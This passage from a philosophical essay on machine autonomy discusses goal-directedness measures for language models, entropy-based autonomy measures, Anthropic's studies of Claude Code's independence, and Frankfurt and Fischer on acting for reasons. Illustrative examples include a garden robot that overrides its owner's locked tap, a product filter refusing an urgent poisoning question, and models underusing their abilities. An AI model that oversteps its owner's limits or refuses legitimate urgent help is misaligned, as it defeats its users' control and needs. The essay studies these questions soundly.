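Austin discusses a close parallel from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who took "the ship could have gone faster" to mean that she would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin noticed that the "if" clause is about the officers, not the ship, and that they would have chosen to *make* her go faster, for instance by opening the throttle. He thought the sentence took this form because a ship is inanimate and nobody seriously credits her with free will. Sea trials can establish a ship's top speed even though the officers make all the choices. A language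 model's score on a set of test questions is the same sort of evidence.

The score isn't evidence against autonomy, though. A student taking an exam answers questions in an order, both chosen by someone else, and we don't conclude that she can't govern herself.

The line between the machine and its prompt can also be drawn in different places. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a string of word fragments and scores each possible next fragment. They count everything else as background conditions, including any standing instructions that the developer inserts before the user's first message. But they call this choice largely a matter of convention, and suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. By that rule, if a manufacturer permanently installed the instruction "keep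 the beds moist" in a garden robot, the instruction would be part of the robot, and the robot's prompt to act would come from inside it. The robot would then have some independence of its user, but because a person wrote the instruction, it would still be an open question whether the goal was the robot's own.

### A measure of how far a machine uses its abilities

Because having an ability does not settle whether a machine uses it, the use needs measuring separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put a number on the use a language model makes of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures mostly looked at how well a system performed, which mixes up two things. A poor result may come from a weak machine doing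 all it can, or from a strong one doing very little. Their formula compares what the machine achieved with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of abilities − random return)

The "return" is the average score on the task, the random return is what a machine would score by acting at random, and the last quantity is what this machine would score if it used its relevant abilities fully. A machine that uses them fully gets 1, and one that does only as well as chance gets 0. A negative result means the machine did worse than chance, and a result above 1 means the evaluators underestimated its abilities.

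Suppose a machine has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, with every height equally likely. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. Say the machine would average 17.5 cm if it fully used its abilities, which is also the average height of a tower made from the two tallest of five blocks. If its towers actually average 17.0 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.0 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0), or 0.8. Suppose a second machine is worse at measuring and could average at most 16.5 cm. If it does average 16.5 cm, it scores 1 because it fully uses its abilities, even though its towers are lower than the first machine's.

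### What Everitt and colleagues found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, and ran each model 30 times in each setting. In the two-block tower, one of the four main tasks, they did not give the model the blocks' heights, but they let it measure any block any number of times and told it that the measurements were noisy and that repeating them would help.

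Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error considerably. The typical error of one measurement was a tenth of the block's height, or about 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block, and the average of sixteen measurements has a typical error of 0.2 cm. If one block were 8.0 cm tall and another 8.5 cm, a model that measured each once would pick the wrong one as taller about a third of the time. With sixteen measurements of each, it would be wrong about 4% of the time.

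In another task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In a harder version, it had to build the towers move by move. One move in five went wrong at random, and the program sometimes added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to its reports. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

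To find out what each model could have achieved, the researchers tested it on the parts of each task separately. For the tall tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that estimated every block's height with errors of the same size and stacked the two that seemed tallest. They ran ten thousand simulated rounds to calculate the return the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

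Most of the models fell short of that return on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information, though the gap was small enough to be chance. The shortfall was clearest in measuring. Every model measured a block significantly fewer times when it needed the height for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

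Skill and use of skill also differed in other ways. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high on goal-directedness in that task because they moved blocks about as well as they had when that was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved blocks almost perfectly on request but did no better than the other models when the moves were part of the larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

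Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash on the tall-tower task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The effect was largest with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model stayed far below what its abilities allowed. So the evaluator's words can set the task and also supply some of the effort, though in this case not all of it.

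To calculate the scores, Everitt and colleagues took a model's performance on a small part of a task as the measure of its ability, but a model may hold back on that part too. If it could take thirty useful measurements but takes only three, even when measuring is its only job, the formula uses its accuracy after three as the best it can do. The model might then score 1 without ever having done its best. The researchers assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible and fits their results, but an evaluator would still do well to read a high score as an upper estimate.

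A low score could also result from a model's training. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model may measure each block only once because of that training. It would then be pursuing a goal its developers instilled at the expense of the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that people constantly make similar trade-offs, as when someone weighs a task against the wish to save energy. The researchers measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

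The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025, and developers have released many stronger ones since, so the scores may not hold for current systems. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but those kept inventing the program's replies to their moves, which made systematic testing difficult. The method remains more useful than the results because it compares each model with its own abilities rather than a fixed standard.

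### Mistakes that follow from a wrong map

A machine may also use its abilities fully and still fail because it has misjudged its surroundings. For example, a garden robot whose map shows roses where there is gravel will score badly, however carefully it waters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures by examining what a model represents internally as well as what it does.

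GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model chosen partly for its manageable size, navigated simulated mazes one step at a time. It could see the whole maze, written out as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. Every step it took in an open grid was on a shortest route to the goal, but this fell to 66.6% of steps in the most heavily walled mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout and not to incidental features of the text.

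A useless key did distract the agent. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in about two thirds of runs. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games.

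To find out how the agent represented its position and surroundings, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict what occupied each square from the agent's internal activity. The better classifier was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less precise about walls. The researchers then checked the agent's steps against this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate.

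This suggests that many of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure probably overstates this somewhat, because there are only four possible moves, often including two equally good ones, so some wrong steps would fit the decoded map by chance. In most conditions, the agent's steps also matched the real maze slightly better than they matched the decoded map, so the classifier did not capture everything the agent was using.

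Other classifiers could partly predict the agent's next moves. After the agent had finished its reasoning, the best of them identified its next step 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, it identified the next step only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did afterward. It got all of the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. So the model's internal activity carried some information about the route beyond the next move.

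The researchers could not establish that the agent steps where it does because of the map they decoded. Its behaviour did not change when they altered its internal activity at a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Their results also come from one model in one simple kind of maze.

### Why a high score is not self-government

The experiments with blocks and mazes are evidence that certain language models partly meet Malle and Scheutz's condition for intentional action, since the models used information to pursue a goal. A machine that scored near 0 whatever its goal would have abilities but never combine them to pursue anything. It is hard to see how such a machine could govern itself, even if it had ends of its own, because it could do nothing to achieve them.

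But the evaluator chooses the goal used in the formula, deciding what counts as a good return before the machine does anything. She can ask for the tallest tower in one test and two equal towers in the next. A machine that scores 1 on both has shown that it fully uses its abilities for whatever she asks. This is useful in a tool, but we can't infer from it whether the machine could have refused the task or would keep building if she stopped asking.

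Governing oneself can even lower the score. Suppose a household rates its garden robot by how green the lawn is, and the robot stops watering when it learns of a drought. Because it could keep the lawn green but doesn't, its goal-directedness towards that goal falls, perhaps to 0. A robot that ignored the drought would score 1. The score of the clerk from the previous section would also fall if she decided not to post any more unfair rejections. Everitt and colleagues similarly say that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

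A low score also doesn't show that a machine is acting on its own judgment. Nothing in Gemini 1.5 Pro's written reasoning suggests that it stopped measuring because it had decided tall towers were a waste of effort. Arghal and colleagues' agent departed from its instructions when it went after a key it had no use for, but it showed no sign of having judged those instructions inadequate. Both models used less of their abilities than the task called for, and the drought-conscious robot would appear to have done the same to someone who saw only its score.

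## Testing whether the machine works independently

The language models that stacked blocks for Everitt and colleagues did nothing until a researcher gave them a task. After that, nobody told them how many measurements to take or which block to move next. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that they did or did not work independently.

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who study systems of interacting programs, treat autonomy as a three-part relation in which an agent X is autonomous from another agent Y about a goal B. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, uses their formula to sort different models of autonomy. A garden robot that starts watering when its sensor gives a low reading is autonomous from its owner about when to water, but not from its manufacturer if the manufacturer chose the level that triggers it.

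Independence also comes in degrees. Sanchis describes a scale by Barber and colleagues on which an agent ranks lowest if it carries out another agent's orders, higher if it works with others towards a common goal, higher still if it plans and carries out its own actions, and highest if it plans for other agents too. An agent can have a different level for each goal. Sanchis thinks calling a whole agent autonomous without saying in what respect causes confusion. People plainly have some autonomy, but no human would have it if it meant control over all of one's actions and internal states.

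### Three criteria for independence

Sanchis reports that Jennings and Wooldridge require an autonomous agent to act without direct intervention by humans or other agents and to control its own actions and internal state. They accept that a simple thermostat qualifies.

Franklin and Graesser set a stricter test. Their autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of "its own agenda", so as to affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails, presumably because the payslips it prints don't affect what it reads next month. The thermostat still passes, because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next. Somebody else set it to 20 degrees, so "its own agenda" can only mean an agenda stored in the device. One could read "own" more strictly and require the agent to produce its goals from its own motivations, as Luck and d'Inverno do.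 That would rule out the thermostat, but the test would then be about the agent's goals rather than whether it works independently.

Russell and Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, judge a machine's autonomy by where its knowledge came from. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds their criterion into a two-level account. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start behaving by itself, as animals can but a television cannot. It is highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Dung adds this second condition because a designer who fixed most of a system's dispositions in advance still controls much of what it does. The thermostat does not meet it because it learns nothing. Cats do, despite their many innate dispositions, because they acquire new preferences during their lives and their behavior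 is not stereotyped.

These criteria test for independence from different people. A machine that acts without intervention is independent of its operator, while one that relies on learning is independent of its designer. A robot that welds the same seam all night is largely independent of its operator but not of its designer. ChatGPT is more independent of its designers, who did not write out what it knows, but Dung points out that it does nothing until someone gives it a prompt.

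Learning can also make a machine autonomous in only one respect. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input, and it came up with moves that nobody had taught it. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, AlphaZero became autonomous from its designers about how to play, but not about what counts as winning.

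Learning sometimes makes an agent less independent. A dog that has learned to sit on command is easier to control than one that has not. Dung's full version of the criterion handles this case because it requires behaviour and goals that the designer did not deliberately give the system, and the trainer deliberately taught the dog to sit. Testing a machine against it therefore means establishing who determined what the machine learned, which is harder than establishing whether it learned.

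A machine can pass all three tests and still have little autonomy. Chai and Railton describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it, starts up now and then to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. It works without intervention, pursues a clean floor as a thermostat pursues a temperature, and relies partly on a map that its designer could not have supplied. They are willing to call it an agent, though a very limited one.

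### A measure in bits

Researchers have also tried to put a number on independence. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, offered what they called a tentative measure. It starts from a division between a system and its environment, and uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p, the entropy is

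H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The measure of autonomy, which Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes out in full, is a difference between two such quantities:

A = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment and own previous state)

The vertical bar means "given". To calculate A, we take how uncertain the system's next state is when we know what the environment has been doing, and subtract how uncertain it is when we also know the system's previous state. The result is the part of the next state that depends on the system's own past and not on its surroundings.

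The smallest possible machine, a lamp that is either on or off, shows how this works. Every second it receives a signal of 0 or 1, each equally likely. One could wire the lamp in several ways.

| What the lamp does | Uncertainty given the signal | A |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ignores the signal and tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Changes when the signal is 1, stays as it is when the signal is 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
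| Ignores the signal and blinks on and off | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The signal fully determines what the copying lamp does, so knowing the lamp's previous state adds no information. Neither the signal nor the previous state helps predict what the coin-tossing lamp does. One bit of uncertainty remains whether or not we know the previous state, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

The third lamp's next state is the exclusive-or of its input and its current state. If the signal is 1, we know that the lamp has just changed, but not whether it is now on. Learning its previous state removes that uncertainty, so A is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a one-bit machine can score. This assumes that we know only a limited number of recent signals. An observer who knew the lamp's starting state and every signal since could work out its current state without looking at it, and for her A would be 0. The blinking lamp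 also scores 1 bit for someone who arrives at a random moment, because she can't predict its state until she has seen it once.

The measure proposed by Bertschinger and colleagues is good at distinguishing autonomy from randomness, which some engineers have treated as related. Sanchis built a program that travelled around a network of computers collecting the names of the people logged in. A fixed procedure selected how it would travel, and a random draw then determined whether the program kept that choice, travelled at random instead or stopped. Sanchis argues that the draw protects the program from any recurring form of command. By their measure, the draw makes the program harder to predict but adds nothing to its autonomy, just as the coin adds nothing to the lamp's.

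But a machine can get the highest possible score and still be trivial. The exclusive-or lamp may be a special case, because Bertschinger and colleagues warn that the measure works well only when the environment and the system do not determine the result jointly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives exclusive-or as the standard example of such joint determination. It compares A with a simpler quantity, A*, which leaves out the environment and measures only how much information the previous state gives about the next one. The exclusive-or lamp gets the highest score on A but 0 on A*, since half of all signals change it. The blinking lamp, however, scores 1 bit on both, and nobody supposes that it governs itself.

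The lamps with a score of 1 all have a memory that affects what they do next. In a short summary of the work, Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. A garden robot that keeps track of when it last watered each bed would probably score higher than one that reacts only to its sensor. That difference is a reason to deny that the first robot merely responds to its surroundings, but it is not evidence either way about whether the robots have values.

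The measure gets harder to apply when a machine changes its surroundings. Suppose the robot waters a bed on Monday and stays in the shed on Tuesday because the soil is wet. If we take the state of the soil as given, it entirely explains Tuesday's behaviour, but the soil is wet because of the robot. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A* for a system that fully controls its environment. When the system and its environment affect each other, observation alone can't show which of them is responsible for the behaviour, so they define a causal version of the measure for cases where we know how the two interact. Albantakis explains that causal measures of this kind rely on intervention, in which the experimenter sets the system to a given state and sees what follows, instead of waiting for the state to occur.

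She adds that a score based on observation depends on the agent's task and surroundings at the time, so it is not a property of the agent alone. It also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues prove that A and A* never decrease as we count more of the surroundings as part of the system. The function that Harding and Sharadin identify with a language model keeps nothing from one step to the next and receives the text it has written so far as input. A is 0 if we count only that function as the machine, but the same product can score above 0 if we include the stored text.

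### Profiles instead of a single score

Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, introduced the journal issue in which the 2008 measure appeared, and warned readers in *Autonomy: What is it?* (2008) not to expect different clarifications of autonomy to be equivalent or even consistent. One response is to stop looking for a single quantity.

Dung takes this approach to agency in general. He describes each system by its position on five dimensions, of which autonomy is one:

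- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means that it helps us predict a system to say that it aims for some state in many situations and restores that state after disturbances. (The score of Everitt and colleagues measures something else, how fully a machine uses its abilities.) A chess program qualifies and a pocket calculator does not.
- Autonomy means functioning without intentional intervention from outside, at the two levels described above.
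- Efficacy is the power to affect the world without anyone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, because a person must act on what it writes.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be useful for reaching another, and grows with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which Dung thinks may require the ability to reflect on them.

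Separating autonomy from efficacy is helpful because people tend to confuse them. Dung gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes. She lacks efficacy but scores high on every other dimension of agency. A character in a video game acts without prompting but affects only a virtual world. Dung denies that we can always say which of two such systems has more agency.

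Chai and Railton also prefer a profile. They recognise a minimal level, where a system starts one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, as a nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch does. They think the levels above that do not fit on one scale, so they list seven capacities instead: representing the world and oneself, having and pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and autonomy.

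Their seventh capacity differs from the others because they define it as exercising the first six more or less independently of outside control. A vehicle that plans its route unaided but stops learning whenever its engineers freeze its software would be autonomous in planning but not in learning. This definition fits the suggestion, drawn from Ryle's cricket match, that autonomy is a way of using faculties rather than an additional faculty. It also means that nobody could install autonomy in a machine that had none of the other six capacities.

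Dung's criterion of starting by oneself is easier to meet than it sounds. A programmer could add a timer that sends a language model the same prompt every morning: "Check the inbox and deal with anything urgent." The model and timer together would start work daily with no one present. The model itself would be unchanged, so if the timer made anything more independent, it would be the whole product.

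### How independently current agents work

According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), existing methods applied while engineers were designing or testing a system, and none measured autonomy by observing systems in ordinary use. For programs built on language models, people mostly classified how the programs were put together.

Mitchell and colleagues propose levels that run from a model with no effect on the program to a system that writes and runs its own code. They say higher levels correspond to both less input from the user and less code from the developer, but either can occur without the other. A developer can write every step of a backup program that runs each night without a user, and a system that writes its own code may still wait for its user to approve each piece. The levels describe what a program's structure leaves to the model,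 but one has to watch people using the program to learn how much the model does alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's language model, Claude, works without stopping. It draws on records of Claude Code, a product in which Claude reads files, edits software and runs commands for a user. A "turn" lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in late September 2025 one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

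Turn length is a rough guide to independence, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a program that hangs for ten minutes adds ten minutes to its turn without doing anything independently. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of interruptions by apparent cause, Claude attributed 17% of them to its being slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets Claude run watches for trouble and steps in. If so, experienced users were still supervising Claude, but in a different way.

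Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in others it asked for a missing password or for approval.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (such as what to build and when it is done) and execution (such as which files to change). People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and occasionally more than 100.

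All of this evidence comes from one company's records of its own product, and Claude did much of the classifying. Most of the work was software development, where people can run the result to check it, so they may supervise more loosely than they would in medicine or law. The June study also left out sessions with no human interaction, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. Those sessions are presumably among the most independent, so the study's reported division of decisions may understate how much Claude does alone.

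In the February study, Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual uses of software tools across many customers' products, on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 on average. Sending meeting reminders, which calendar programs have done unattended for decades, scored 7.6. High scores like these show that nobody was giving instructions at the time, but an agent can get them with very little judgement.

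### Whether the independence is only permission

Users can change how independently an agent works without changing the agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings, so part of the independence that Anthropic measured depends on those settings. In the June study, Claude typically took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with twelve for an expert. The difference remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work and model family. Mitchell and colleagues likewise describe rising autonomy as people ceding control.

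The February data suggest that Anthropic's models could handle a good deal more autonomy than they exercise. Anthropic infers this because turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each model release if better models were the only cause. The smooth rise does not prove it, since the users, their tasks and the product were also changing. A better test would give different models the same tasks and permissions, then give one model the same tasks under different permissions.

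Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product construct autonomy together, and that it is not a fixed property of a model. This seems right about the independence an agent has on a given occasion, but the machine may still contribute something of its own. A hospital can grant or withdraw a junior surgeon's permission to operate unsupervised, but the ability to do the operation is hers. Similarly, a program written to print prime numbers would still only print primes if its user approved in advance everything it might do. Permission removes an obstacle, but it doesn't help a machine that can't work unaided.

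Claude's requests for clarification are harder to classify. Each one ends a turn and so lowers the measured independence, but the user did not make Claude stop, and Anthropic remarks that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency. A program that never asked about ambiguities would run for longer and so look more independent. However, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is unclear, so Claude's independence from its user in these cases partly reflects its developer's wishes.

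Most of the decisions that users hand over are also about how to reach a goal. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and that the systems are free mainly to form sub-goals and carry out plans. In some sessions in the June study, though, Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions and took about 16 actions per prompt. But a user who types "make the website better" leaves the planning to Claude by saying so little, and she can take over the planning again with her next message.

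A machine could also work independently without permission. Suppose an owner locks her tap during a drought and her garden robot uses the neighbour's instead. The robot is now more independent of her, and she did not grant it that independence. But its program may just send it to the nearest working tap whenever the soil is dry, so that it responds to a lock exactly as it would to a blocked pipe. To find out whether it did anything more, we would have to know whether the drought, or the owner's reason for locking the tap, could have changed what it did.

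## Testing whether the machine acts for reasons of its own

Even if the drought could change what the garden robot does about the locked tap, the reason may not be the robot's own. A programmer could have written a rule that stops the watering in a drought.

Some philosophers explain what makes a reason or motive an agent's own by appealing to the agent's reflection on its desires. Others appeal to its sensitivity to reasons, or to whether its reasons explain what it did.

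### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt approached the problem in 1971 by comparing people addicted to a drug. An addict's craving is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. He may also have a second-order desire, a desire about his desires, such as the wish to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move one to act a second-order volition.

The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt writes that when the craving wins, this addict can say that a force other than his own moved him (quoted in Pomona College's notes on the article). The willing addict wants his craving to move him. If it faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting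 desires but has no preference about which wins.

On a strict version of this account, the willing addict governs himself when he takes the drug and the unwilling addict doesn't, although neither could have resisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that the agent's higher-order attitudes don't have to be sensible or come from any particular source. So a machine would fail if it were a wanton, an agent that doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act, but not merely because its program determines what it does or because somebody else gave it its desires.

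The usual objection is that the endorsement must itself be endorsed. The unwilling addict may want to quit only because his family has nagged him for years, and he may resent wanting it. If his wish to quit counts as his own only when he endorses it, he needs a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on. Ryle's regress of volitions has the same form. Frankfurt first replied that a "decisive commitment" ends the series, and later that the agent need only be satisfied with her motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of restlessness or resistance.

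*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats the approaches of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin as different answers to the regress. It calls Frankfurt's approach structural, because that approach concerns how the agent's attitudes fit together, and Dworkin's procedural. For Dworkin, autonomy is a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them, so it depends on how the agent arrived at the endorsement. Alfred Mele, whom the article also counts as a proceduralist, adds a condition on the agent's history.

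Dworkin's version suits machines better, because being satisfied with a motive counts toward autonomy only in an agent that could have been dissatisfied with it. A thermostat can't be dissatisfied with its setting, so it would trivially meet Frankfurt's later condition if we applied that condition to things that can't reflect.

### What endorsement would require of a machine

An engineer could easily build a machine with the structure of Frankfurt's hierarchy. She could give the garden robot a number for how strongly it favours a green lawn, and a rule that lowers the number whenever the water bill gets too high. The rule would then change one of the robot's motives. But it was the engineer who considered whether a green lawn is worth the money when she wrote the rule, and the robot cannot assess whether the rule is a good one.

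*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that Frankfurt's kind of reflection seems to go beyond the standard model of a rational agent, which pursues one fixed measure of how good each outcome is. In January 2025 it reported that no research had investigated whether AI systems could reflect in this way, or what exactly it would mean for them to do so. It also leaves open whether reasoning within a conversation would be enough to change a system's goals, or whether the system would have to keep learning.

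Suppose a language model writes, halfway through a conversation, that it has been too eager to agree with the user and would rather not be. If it then disagrees more often, the sentence has had some effect. But the model starts the next conversation from the same function as before, so unless the product has stored the sentence, the resolution affects at most one conversation.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also holds that our desires become "ours" in a new sense when we endorse them on reflection. But a model can produce the words "I endorse this preference" as easily as any other words. We believe an addict who says he rejects his craving partly because he throws the drug away and goes to a clinic. The corresponding test for a machine would be whether a tendency weakens after the machine rejects it, including when nobody reminds the machine of the rejection.

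In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require authenticity, which is less demanding than governing oneself by self-made rules. They think the latter requires some form of consciousness, and they don't want their test to assume that. An agent's conduct is authentic when it comes from what that individual has experienced and learned, and not from outside manipulation or distortion. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, how it can interact with them, and its "accessible history", meaning what it has itself learned and achieved.

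They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested combining an existing agent architecture with modules like Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. A garden robot that stopped watering one corner after flooding it twice would have an accessible history in their sense. That would make its behaviour individual, since another robot of the same model might still flood the corner. It wouldn't show that the robot cared about floods or could have asked whether it should care. So this kind of authenticity is some evidence that the machine's conduct is its own, but Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted much more.

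### Fischer and Ravizza's standard

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed their account as a theory of moral responsibility, but philosophers also use it as an account of autonomy. It rests on what Fischer calls guidance control, which doesn't require the power to do otherwise. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer imagines steering his car to the right in the normal way, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right whatever he did. He couldn't have made the car go left, but he did guide it to the right. He would not have guided it if he had jerked the wheel in a sneeze.

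On Fischer's account, an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean the way the action came about, such as ordinary practical reasoning or hypnosis. To test whether a mechanism is responsive, we keep it the same, change the reasons, and ask what the agent would have done. The account is compatible with every action having prior causes, so it doesn't rule out machines just because their programs are deterministic.

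Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the moderate standard exactly. It has two parts:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons. There must be a range of possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and these situations must form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral ones.
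- The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive. In at least one possible situation, the agent must recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise for that reason.

They illustrate the need for a pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose she would have recognised that $5 million was too much for the ticket, but not that $6 million was. Unless some explanation makes sense of this difference, we should doubt that she is responsible even for buying the $50 ticket. We should have the same doubt about a garden robot that recognised a ten-week drought as a reason to stop watering, but not a twelve-week one.

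The standard for reactivity is much lower, because Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they think, it can react to all of them. Many philosophers reject this, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up Mele's objection that the condition is inadequate. Suppose a robot recognises droughts, floods and hosepipe bans as reasons to stop watering, but keeps watering through all of them and would stop only if its shed caught fire. The robot is weakly reactive, yet it would be odd to say that it can react to the drought. The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is especially doubtful for machines, since an engineer can connect only the fire alarm to the off switch. Fischer says he could give up the claim and keep his main conclusions.

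Todd and Tognazzini object to the receptivity condition. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that yours is. He passes the general test, yet it seems unfair to blame him. They consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This seems right for machines because, as BERT's reliance on rules of thumb showed, a good general record is weak evidence that a machine can recognise the particular reason at stake.

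### Recognising a reason or merely detecting it

In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2024) argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it, and for a Venus flytrap to close on its prey, although neither is an agent. If so, a working smoke detector does what it has reason to do. Critics of machine agency would say that it acts in accordance with its reasons but not for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports this distinction in its survey of the debate.

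Fischer and Ravizza use the word "recognise" to exclude the smoke detector, but they say little about how to tell recognition from detection in a machine. We could borrow Harding and Sharadin's procedure of varying what matters to a task and what doesn't. If the garden robot recognises a drought as a reason, it should respond in the same way to a letter from the water company, a radio bulletin and a dry river, whereas a detector tuned to one signal would not. The robot should also ignore a letter about another county's drought.

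It is also hard to say what counts as the mechanism. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* questions whether we know how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions or tell whether they are sensitive enough to reasons. Suppose a filter blocks everything a language model writes about poisons. A user explains that her child has swallowed weedkiller, and the product still refuses to answer. The model might have responded to that reason, but the filter couldn't. If we hold the whole product fixed, the refusal didn't come from a responsive mechanism.

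### Whether only people can meet the standard

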